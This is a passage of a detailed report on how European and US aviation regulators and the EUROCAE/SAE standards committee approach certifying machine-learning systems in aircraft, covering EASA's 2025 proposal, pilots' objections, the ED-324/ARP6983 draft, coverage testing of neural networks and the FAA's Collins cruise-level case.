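The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. Its full title, given in Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), shows that it consists of detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. These are general requirements for any part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first stage of a two-stage proposal. The second stage will connect the general requirements to the existing rules for each field.

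The Act's influence is clearest in the parts of EASA's guidance that have little to do with training a model. Waller's slides link EASA's ethics objectives to the Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These objectives cover unfair bias and users' emotional attachment to a system, which a conventional standard for aircraft software would have no reason to address.

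The proposal keeps the main limits of the concept papers. EASA told the training magazine Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that it classifies systems by their authority, initially limits their criticality, and doesn't permit a safety-related system to keep learning in operation. A company can still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

### The pilots' objections

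The most detailed public criticism comes from pilots. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and cautioned against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited". This directly challenges Level 2B, where the user has only partial authority. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by ECA and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, calls for regulation to address three urgent challenges, the first of which is the rights of aviation professionals over data. IFALPA (2025) summarises the paper's position as AI supporting pilots and never replacing them.

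EASA can reply that a Level 2 user can intervene in every action and remains accountable for the operation. But the pilot is then accountable for decisions that the system makes partly on its own, and has to notice a bad one in time to intervene. The pilots' objection is strongest when events move fast, as on a landing approach.

The ECA also wants AI certified to the same standards as everything else in aviation, and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses. EASA agrees if this means the same level of safety, but few trained models could pass if it means the same methods, because nobody can review a neural network's parameters as if they were code. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the black box fully, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much confidence testing can provide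 without an understanding of how the model works, and the generalisation bounds suggest that the answer differs between a level D advisory display and a level A control.

The ECA also wants the data that pilots generate to be used only with their collective consent, and a legal agreement to compensate them for its commercial value. This could directly affect how models are trained, because learning assurance requires data that represents real operations, and much of that data comes from flights with pilots on board. If it were restricted, developers could have to negotiate for it or rely more on simulation.

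### Beyond learning

On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from rules or stored knowledge) (EASA, 2026). Andrew Mitchell, the head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or Level 3B before 2050, so the guidance for advanced automation comes years before its expected use.

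Symbolic AI is hard to fit into a framework built on learning assurance. An expert system with hand-written rules has no training data and needs no generalisation bound, and a reviewer can read its rules. EASA had prepared for the wider scope in Issue 02 by placing learning assurance under a broader heading, "AI assurance". It also said that it did not intend to cover rule-based algorithms that regulators had already certified, and that it would define a boundary for each approach. The boundary matters to manufacturers because a conventional flight computer also follows rules, and its developers would not want the new duties that would come with classifying it as AI.

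EASA's binding rules are less advanced. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March, and that in September EASA had still not responded to them or issued the second proposal, which will contain the rules for individual fields. Until EASA adopts the rules, applicants have to agree the details with the agency project by project. The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 may later offer an accepted method.

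## ED-324/ARP6983: the machine learning constituent between system and software

In June 2019 two aviation standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, each set up a committee on AI. The committees work as one group on a document that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. Engineers from Airbus and Thales chair the European committee, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and liaisons from EASA, the FAA and Brazil's aviation authority attend the meetings.

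The group's first job was to compare existing standards with the way engineers develop trained models. EUROCAE wanted a report within six months, but SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, usually called the Statement of Concerns, came out after nearly two years, on 30 April 2021. It covers standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware, and for ground equipment. The committee seems to have expected a negative result, because according to the rationale in SAE's catalogue entry for the report, the analysis should explain "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used".

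Many of the concerns, such as gaps in the training data and behaviour that nobody intended or can explain, also appear in the work on cars. Bezzecchi and colleagues list another that matters especially in aircraft. Engineers describe a model's performance with probabilities, but the model has to work with conventional equipment that behaves in a fully specified way. Engineers have to account for the resulting uncertainty in the safety analysis and decide what to monitor and record in flight.

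Committee members explained in slides for an FAA meeting (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) that a machine produces the low-level design of a trained model, so nobody can trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs.

The committee also drew on AMLAS, UL 4600 and the 2021 white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, which the DEEL certification workgroup in Toulouse wrote for aerospace, railways and cars. A second report, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), is a 25-page taxonomy of AI techniques that gives the group a common vocabulary but no guidance or objectives.

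### One test, full coverage

The established testing method in DO-178C, the 2011 aviation software standard, can fit trained models badly. Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests executed. If a line never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may be unnecessary.

The measure gets stricter with the software's level. Level D doesn't require it. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds MC/DC, which checks that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

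Suppose a program warns pilots when the aircraft needs more runway than it has left. One line of its code increases the estimated stopping distance if the runway is wet. If no test includes a wet runway, the coverage report shows that this line never ran, so the testers know they missed that case.

Now suppose a very small neural network does the job instead. Its inputs are the distance the aircraft needs, x1, and the runway left, x2, both in kilometres:

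```
h1 = max(0, a*x1 + b*x2)
h2 = max(0, c*x1 + d*x2)
y = e*h1 + f*h2
warn = (y > 0)
```

Training has set a, d and e to 1, and b, c and f to −1. With these values y equals x1 − x2, so the network is always right. A tester enters the case of an aircraft that needs 2 km and has 3 km left. The network calculates h1 = 0, h2 = 1 and y = −1, and gives no warning. This one test runs all four statements, so it achieves 100% statement coverage.

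If the tester replaces the six parameters with random numbers, the same test still executes all four statements. It also executes all four if e and f swap values, although the network then warns pilots whenever the runway is long enough and gives no warning whenever it is too short.

The swapped network would fail the test, since the right answer was no warning. But testers use coverage to judge whether they have run enough tests, and by this measure they can stop after one. The stricter measures hardly help, because they require only one more test. A second test, with an aircraft that needs 3 km and has 2 km left, reverses the outcome of every decision. Each decision has only one condition, so the two tests also satisfy MC/DC.

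Full-sized networks give similar results. *DeepXplore* (2017), a paper on a testing tool, ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, for tasks such as image recognition and steering a car. The ten inputs executed every line of the Python code in all 15 cases. But neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output passes a set threshold, never exceeded 34% and was below 4% for the three driving networks.

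They concluded that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how thorough a test is. It does at least show that ten inputs leave most of a network's neurons inactive. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) explains why a high score is still weak evidence. Testers of ordinary software assume that inputs following the same path through the code behave alike, so one can stand for the others. This assumption fails for neural networks, because a tiny adversarial change to an image can change the output. More varied inputs don't necessarily raise neuron coverage either. The aviation committee therefore couldn't fix DO-178C by replacing one coverage measure with another.

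### A container of items, or part of one

Aircraft engineers already had standards at two levels: ARP4754 for the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C and DO-254 for individual software and hardware items. ED-324/ARP6983 adds a layer between them, the machine learning constituent, with its own requirements and evidence.

The new layer deals with the ML constituent, a bounded set of one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. It can consist of software, hardware or both, and developers treat it as a single entity for assurance. It resembles EASA's AI/ML constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues also compare the new layer with an older precedent, DO-297, which covers avionics in which several functions share one computing platform.

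For model-based development, standards bodies instead wrote a supplement to DO-178C. A software supplement would have been awkward for machine learning, because a constituent can include hardware and span several items. In its slides, the committee gives a more general reason for adding a layer: the new standard fills a gap without disturbing the standards around it. A manufacturer can keep the software process that regulators already know.

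A constituent takes one of two forms, which the committee calls categories 1 and 2. A category 1 constituent contains items. A runway finder like EASA's could contain a hardware item that shrinks and cleans up the camera image, a software item that runs the network, and a second software item that turns the network's output into a position. System engineers assign requirements to the constituent as a whole, and its developers divide them among the three items. "Finds the runway in 98% of images" is a requirement for the constituent, since no item can meet it alone.

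In category 2, the constituent is part of one item. For example, developers might replace a large fuel consumption table in a flight management program with a small neural network to save memory. The network is then part of a software item that is mostly ordinary code. The item still has one development assurance level and one set of software plans, but it also needs the evidence about data and training that a constituent requires.

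The category also determines which conventional evidence developers have to revisit after retraining. A new fuel network changes the flight management program, so developers have to consider the effects on the rest of that program. A new runway network changes only one of three items, but the other two may no longer suit it, for example because it needs sharper images. In both cases, developers also need new evidence about the constituent.

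In aviation, an ML component can consist of several items or be only part of one, and the committee did not have to broaden the meaning of "item" to cover either case.

### From the training computer to DO-178C

Work on a constituent starts with the learning lifecycle, the first half of the W-shaped process that EASA also uses. The constituent's requirements have to come from the system level rather than from the training data, because if the training images were the whole specification, there would be nothing to check them against.

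The team then has to give the model to programmers who will build it under DO-178C, a standard that calls for complete requirements. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains how the draft provides them. The team writes an ML model description, which sets out every operation in the network, the order in which data flows between operations, and the final parameters. It leaves out anything that matters only for training, such as the learning rate.

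This description allows developers to use DO-178C unchanged. They cannot write a complete specification for recognising a runway, but after training they can specify the arithmetic the network performs. Programmers can then trace each line of code to an operation in the description, and reviewers can check it. Coverage measures also become meaningful again, although they only help to show whether the code performs the specified arithmetic. The learning lifecycle addresses whether that arithmetic recognises runways.

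For parts of the constituent built as hardware, the team uses DO-254 in the same way. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a chip for running neural networks and already treats compliance with both standards as a key consideration for the chip's compiler. DO-254 dates from 2000 and is being revised, for reasons that go well beyond machine learning. EUROCAE expects the new edition in 2028, so hardware teams may have to learn it soon after ED-324 appears.

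### Did the trained behaviour survive?

The finished program will rarely give exactly the same numbers as the model on the training computer. Even the order of addition can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first should give −99,999,999, but the format can't represent that number and rounds it to −100,000,000, so the total is 0.

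Valot and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA consider three ways to deal with this. Developers can repeat all the earlier verification on the aircraft's computer. They can reproduce the training software's behaviour exactly, which is very expensive and works only for one version of that software. Or they can decide in advance how much the behaviour on the aircraft's computer may differ from that of the training software, the method the paper develops.

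Take the fuel network again. Let f be the true consumption, f₁ the trained model's estimate and f₂ the estimate on the aircraft's computer. Over the test data,

max |f − f₂| ≤ max |f − f₁| + max |f₁ − f₂|

If the requirement allows an error of 50 kg and the trained model is never wrong by more than 42 kg, the programmers can add up to 8 kg of error when they implement it. This could let them use a smaller number format that runs faster. If the trained model's error could reach 50 kg, they would have to reproduce its outputs exactly to guarantee that the implementation meets the requirement.

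For a network that assigns images to categories, such as "runway" or "taxiway", developers apply the same method to the scores that determine the category. They count how many test images could change category if every score moved by the permitted amount, and check that the accuracy would still be high enough.

The description the programmers work from can specify only the mathematics, or also the number formats, the order of every operation and finally how the hardware carries them out. Each added detail brings f₂ closer to f₁, which leaves more of the 50 kg for the model's own errors but takes more work. Valot and colleagues tried their method on several industrial cases and found that the converted models could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers or on an embedded computer.

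The inequality applies only to the test data. On an untested input, the two versions could differ by more than 8 kg, just as the trained model could be wrong by more than 42 kg. The conversion therefore adds no new kind of uncertainty, but any weakness in the test set also limits the comparison between the two versions.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers can judge whether the implemented model is faithful to the trained one only after integrating it into the surrounding system or software. In the runway finder, for example, testers might run the network's software item on stored images that the training computer prepared, and find that its outputs match the trained model's exactly. On the aircraft, a hardware item prepares the images and may round brightness slightly differently. If the difference is within the hardware item's tolerance, both items pass their tests, and the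 effect on the network's answers appears only when testers run the two together.

### Correct, qualified and sometimes wrong

The committee's slides from August 2025 state that once deployed, "an ML model is software". The model is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may have open problem reports, which record known defects that remain when software is approved. The sensors, processors and memory around the model count as "random hardware", so failure rates apply to this equipment.

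This is more accurate than some of the committee's earlier language. In its founding objectives, which are still on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, the committee wrote that AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which a frozen model does not have.

The same slide, however, says that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Ordinary software with a known error rate of 1% would normally count as broken. The slide's two statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements, including the errors those requirements permit. A runway finder that is allowed to fail on 2% of images and fails on 1% is then correct software. For cars, ISO 21448 similarly counts a technology's known limits as part of the intended behaviour.

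That reading is workable, but the verdict is less clear-cut than it sounds. Suppose the developers must show with 95% confidence that the runway finder misses no more than 2% of images, and they have 1,000 independent test images. They succeed with 12 misses but fail with 13, so a single image can decide whether the model is "correct" even though it hardly changes the evidence. Conventional software has borderline cases too, but developers can usually trace a failed test to a bug and fix it.

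Open problem reports are also hard to apply. An ordinary report describes a specific defect and what triggers it, so that others can judge the danger. If the requirement is a rate, none of the 12 misses is a defect. Even if nine of them show runways at sunrise, the model still meets its requirement and needs no report, unless somebody set a separate limit for sunrise. Developers would be wise to write one anyway, because an airline can act on a known weakness at sunrise but not on an average miss rate.

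Existing practice assigns failure probabilities only to hardware, so if safety analysts treated the runway finder like other software, they would leave its 2% miss rate out of the calculation. They need that figure to decide whether the pilots or another instrument will catch the misses. The slides partly address this by placing performance requirements at the system level, where analysts can see them. The analysts still have to treat the misses as expected behaviour of the function and analyse what happens next.

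The draft therefore classifies the model as a separate technology with its own lifecycle until the team has written the model description, and as software after that. This division is sensible, and it puts nearly all the difficult judgements in the first stage. It also helps explain why the FAA, which would rather evaluate the deployed model, has reservations about a document that concentrates on the development process.

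### What the first issue covers

The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 applies only to supervised learning that finishes before the model enters service. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as air traffic management on the ground. On aircraft, the highest level it allows is C, so developers can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. The slides describe this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

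EASA has the same limit, but in ED-324/ARP6983 it also reflects a lack of consensus. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B. The limit also lets the committee postpone deciding what should replace the stricter coverage measures, because level C requires only statement coverage, which a network's code satisfies almost automatically.

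In a presentation on AI standards, NASA (2023) recommended a different way to start small, beginning with functions that already have a usable specification and a traditional implementation. It also warned that premature standards could do damage. The fuel network would qualify because engineers can compare it with the old table, but the runway finder probably would not, however low its level. NASA's rule limits how hard a failure is to detect, rather than how much harm it can do, as ED-324 does. This would produce stronger evidence, but it would exclude many of the perception tasks for which companies most want trained models.

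Human factors and information security are also outside the first issue. That leaves a gap for any system with a display, since pilots have to know when to distrust what it shows. The committee has set up a subgroup for each subject and planned separate reports for the end of 2026. Reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning should follow by June 2027. A second issue of the standard would then cover more techniques.

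### Ballots and dates

The committee originally hoped to publish the standard by mid-2023, but it was still working on draft 5B at a meeting in Brazil that December. SAE Update (2024), the organisation's magazine, reported "excellent progress" in resolving "conflicting views" but didn't describe the disagreements. It called the planned first issue a minimum viable product, a software term for the simplest version worth releasing.

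SAE's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and produced roughly 1,800 comments, a total that includes spelling corrections as well as objections to the whole method. The committee was still working through them when EUROCAE opened its own consultation on 1 August. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September, and EUROCAE received extensive comments from across the industry. Both organisations have to approve the same text under separate procedures, so a change that satisfies one set of reviewers may need approval from the other.

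The consultation draft was called a "Process Standard" for products "Implementing AI", but EUROCAE now lists the document under a more modest and accurate title, "Development and Assurance considerations" for systems that use machine learning.

The planned publication date of ED-324/ARP6983 has slipped from June to December 2026. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, after a second SAE ballot in March. EUROCAE's annual report gave the third quarter of 2026. By June, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on what AI governance can learn from aviation, was giving December as the date. On 27 October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

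The delay also affects regulation. EASA's rule proposal of November 2025 refers to the draft, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency was worried the standard would come too late for its rulemaking. EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to serve both aircraft and air traffic management, covers constituents and models from end to end, and reflects practice across a wide range of the industry, including experience from current certification projects.

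EASA and the FAA each accept DO-178C in their own guidance. ED-324/ARP6983 would need the same acceptance from both regulators, which they can't give until the committee has finished the text.

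## FAA: approval case by case under existing rules

When companies first asked about putting trained models in aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that its binding rules already covered a model that stops learning before it enters service. It chose to agree on the necessary evidence with each company case by case, without creating a new category.

The rules allow this because they are broad. A designer must show that a system performs its intended function and that any failures are mitigated to an acceptable level, however the system works inside. The FAA notes in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that it used the same kind of rules when software first entered aircraft, and it expects them to be adequate again. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, likewise concludes that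 the agency's existing powers generally let it govern AI in commercial aviation.

The FAA's software and hardware guidance is less adaptable than the rules it supports, and the agency considers it inadequate for trained models because it relies on traceability. The FAA kept the rules and left the means of compliance open because it doubted that a single guideline could suit every use of AI when there was so little experience to draw on.

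### The 2024 roadmap

According to the trade publication The Air Current, the FAA released the roadmap quietly at a meeting of specialists, more than four years after EASA released its first. Three of the roadmap's seven principles largely determine how a company gets a trained model approved.

The first is to work within the existing framework and depart from it only where it proves inadequate. If pilots misunderstand an automated system, for example, the FAA wants specialists to treat this as a human factors problem, unless AI adds a risk that other automation lacks.

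Another principle separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A company may collect data in flight and retrain a learned model, but each new version must go through safety assurance. For learning AI, no one can check each version in advance, so the assurance would have to cover the learning itself. The FAA thinks this may require new regulations, and in 2024 it expected the subject to stay at the research stage for more than three years.

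The agency also wants companies to begin with low-risk uses, such as a minor function on an airliner or a more important one on an aircraft where society accepts more risk. On a small drone, level D may be enough even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. The same network might therefore be used on drones years before it could do a comparable job on an airliner.

### The Recommended Cruise Level function

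Collins Aerospace, a large avionics supplier, tested this approach with Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests the best altitude to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company used a compact neural network instead of a computationally intensive algorithm.

Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, said at a 2025 industry conference that the company's aim with the function was to test the certification path, and that it worked directly with the FAA for over a year (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The function was not a new capability. It is at level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot decides. A poor suggestion would normally waste some fuel, or the pilot would reject it.

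It also belongs to the easiest of three types of application that the FAA proposed to study, in which a network quickly approximates the solution to a known mathematical problem. Testers can use a conventional algorithm to calculate the right answer for almost any hypothetical flight. The other two types are recognising features in an image and perceiving the aircraft's surroundings.

Collins started by submitting a white paper with three kinds of information:

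- **Design and intended use:** the network's architecture and its operational design domain.
- **Data and training:** how the company collected and prepared the datasets, and how it trained the network, including the tools and settings.
- **Verification:** test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability, and the criteria for the advisory function.

The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. They recorded the agreement in an Issue Paper, the document the FAA uses to settle a question that its guidance doesn't answer. EASA's equivalent is the certification review item. The approved paper (project number SP06883WI-Q) applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. An Issue Paper settles the method, but the company still has to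 show that its equipment complies.

Although the network is only one part of a larger piece of software, its required assurance level was not reduced. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to the FAA's caution, since the agency requires AI to meet the same safety benchmarks as an equivalent conventional system until it has more experience. A reduction would also have made little sense. The only level below D is E, which is for functions with no effect on safety, so the network would have been left with practically no required assurance. If the network calculated the wrong altitude, even well-written software around it would display that wrong altitude.

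The case is weaker evidence about approval at higher levels, because the requirements that are hard to apply to neural networks begin at level C. Level D requires neither code coverage nor tracing of source code to detailed requirements. Most of the evidence comes from testing the program against its general requirements, which also works for a neural network.

Another company can't be sure the FAA will accept the same method for a different function. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to adoption. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that regulators publish more detailed papers for common uses of AI, so that applicants know what to expect.

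### Six properties of a trained model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them as follows.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs, both inside its design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) |
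| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the model's calculation is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data covers all valid input values |

Precision and expected error sound alike, but precision concerns the modelling data and expected error concerns new inputs.

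Applicants have to turn these properties into requirements for their own system and show that the deployed system meets them. For a function that recommends cruise altitude, a requirement on expected error might be that flying at the recommended altitude burns, on average, no more than 0.5% more fuel than flying at the altitude the conventional algorithm would choose. The 0.5% figure is invented for illustration. Engineers would test the requirement by running both programs on a large number of flights and comparing the fuel burned.

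A sensitivity requirement might be that a 1% change in the aircraft's entered weight changes the recommended altitude by no more than 500 feet. Crews work with estimated weights, so a small error shouldn't produce a very different recommendation. However, airliners cruise at fixed levels, such as 35,000 and 37,000 feet. If the network's output moves from 35,990 to 36,010 feet, rounding to the nearest level changes the displayed recommendation by 2,000 feet. The developers should therefore apply the limit to the network's raw output and decide separately how the display should behave near the midpoint.

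### The finished model or the way it was made?

The FAA's main reservation about ED-324/ARP6983, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the draft emphasises the development process more than the evaluation of the deployed model. Trung Pham, the agency's chief scientific adviser on machine learning, gives an engineering reason for this in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025). He argues that system engineers set an item's requirements without regard to how somebody will build it, so the verification of those requirements shouldn't depend on the method either.

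Pham also assigns responsibility for learning assurance to the developers of the training software, for the model's behaviour to the model's developers, and for the software that goes into the aircraft to the programmers who implement the model. The applicant is responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft. Pham's learning assurance is much narrower than that in EASA's guidance, which extends from the data to the finished component.

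This position is unusual for an agency that has long accepted process evidence for ordinary software. But reviewers can't read a model's parameters as they would code, so a careful process is weaker evidence about the product, and that is a good reason to examine the product more closely.

At an FAA meeting in August 2025, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee argued for process evidence on the grounds that a systematic process limits development errors and unintended behaviour. It said the objectives of such a process become more demanding as the possible effects of a failure become more serious. It also described the approach as performance-based, because system-level requirements still set the performance the model has to reach. Cofer (2023), of Collins, points out that coverage measures are little help with neural networks, so developers need another way to show that training hasn't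 introduced anything unwanted.

Interpreting test results also requires knowing how the model was developed. An assessor who received only a finished model and its test score could not easily tell whether the engineers had kept the test set separate from the training data. The FAA's list includes data completeness, which nobody can measure by examining the deployed model alone. Collins's white paper covered data and training as well as test results. The two sides disagree about emphasis, but neither proposes to rely on only one kind of evidence.

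How much the process matters depends partly on how easily testers can obtain new correct answers. For the cruise altitude function, they could generate ten million realistic flights and compare the network with the conventional algorithm. If the difference never exceeded the permitted error, they could be 95% confident that it would be too large on fewer than three flights in ten million, provided that the generated flights resembled real ones. After such a test, it would hardly matter how Collins had trained the network, so the FAA's position is strongest for this type of function, which it tried first. New correct answers are harder to obtain for a runway finder, because someone has to film and label real approaches or show that simulated ones are realistic. An assessor then has to know where the images came from and what they leave out.

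The roadmap allows for both approaches. It lists the SAE and EUROCAE project and proposes a second industry standard for validating algorithms as black boxes, for use only where such validation is adequate. The FAA let the standards organisations decide which of them would write the second standard.

### One product, two regulators

A company that wants to sell the same equipment in the United States and Europe faces several differences.

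| | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Individual projects, then general guidance | General guidance, then approvals |
| Emphasis of the evidence | Measured properties of the deployed model | The learning process and the resulting model |
| Division of work between people and machines | Four categories for any automated task | Three main AI levels for systems with a trained model |
| Ethics | Considered where it affects safety | Has its own objectives |

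The FAA's four categories come from its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), which treats AI as one form of automation. "Assistive" automation helps a pilot with a task, and "supervised" automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it. "Alternative" automation needs no supervision while it operates, but the pilot can still do the task. With "autonomous" automation, the pilot has no way to do the task. The categories also cover conventional equipment that lands an airliner, which has no AI level under EASA's Issue 02.

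The agencies also disagree about terminology. The FAA tells designers to avoid terms such as "teaming" and "assistant", while EASA calls its Level 2 "human-AI teaming". The FAA is concerned that a pilot who thinks of a system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a person would, and may be unclear about who is responsible.

The FAA addresses ethics only within its legal authority over safety. Biased training data still matters if, for example, it makes a pilot health monitor work better for some ethnic groups than for others, because the monitor has to work for every pilot. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* places bias outside the responsibilities of aviation safety regulators. It also opposes stricter safety requirements for machine learning than for conventional systems with the same risk.

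If Collins took its cruise altitude function to EASA, the function would probably be classified as AI Level 1B because it helps the pilot decide. Its level D is within EASA's limit. Much of the existing evidence could be reused, but EASA would also expect a generalisation bound, proof that converting the network for the aircraft's computer had not degraded it, and explanations that pilots could use. A company going from EASA to the FAA might have to add measurements of sensitivity and confidence. The two regulators' demands don't conflict, so a company could prepare one set of evidence for both, much as Bezzecchi and colleagues advise.

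They warn that duplicate certification would raise costs so much that companies would probably not use machine learning. They work for manufacturers, which have an interest in a single approval. The warning looks exaggerated for a small advisory function, but the extra work could recur each time a company retrains its model. Evans reports that an engineer at the air taxi company Joby Aviation, speaking at the same conference as Ford, said regulators and industry still need to define a way to update models without full recertification.

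A company would have a bigger problem if only one regulator accepted its design. EASA doesn't let a company develop a network at a lower level on the grounds that an independent monitor guards against its failure. The FAA lists such monitors as a research topic and asks why a backup system that can guarantee safe performance isn't the primary system. One possible reason is that the backup is safe but less useful. For example, it might be able to abandon a landing but not complete one. If the FAA accepted this argument for a critical function, the company could still be unable to sell the product in Europe.

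The United States and the EU have a safety agreement that lets their aviation authorities rely on each other's findings. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest using it for AI, along with joint pilot projects and special conditions that both authorities accept. The agreement would help most if the authorities first agreed on what counts as sufficient evidence.

### Policy and research in 2026

In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to harmonise their approval pathways for advanced aviation technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight deck systems. Their leaders will review progress regularly (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). The reported commitments cover automation in general and don't single out machine learning.

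The FAA promised more specific documents in its roadmap. In a policy statement, it would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and in a memo it would list points for them to discuss with the agency. Drafts of both were due by the end of 2024. Position papers on particular uses of machine learning would follow in early 2026, once the agency had experience from several projects that it could generalise. The FAA set no date for advisory circulars, the type of document it uses to accept DO-178C. It isn't clear from the public record whether any of these documents has become final policy.

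The FAA has funded research into an alternative to the usual software process, based on three "overarching properties". Intent means that the requirements capture what people need from the product, and correctness means that the product meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything else the product does causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI, because a network may have learned to do something the requirements don't call for.

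*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an aircraft that has just touched down. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway, and a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The flight management system receives these estimates and steers the aircraft with the autopilot. The team, from General Electric's successor companies, builds structured arguments that connect the network's data, accuracy and robustness to the dangers for the whole aircraft. This is close to a safety case, and it includes a requirement on the flight management system.

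An earlier study by the same project used a level D function with a simple operating environment. For this one, the researchers assumed level A to test the arguments harder. They found the results promising but called for more work on whether the method is robust and practical across different levels of criticality and autonomy. The runway system is hypothetical, and the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.
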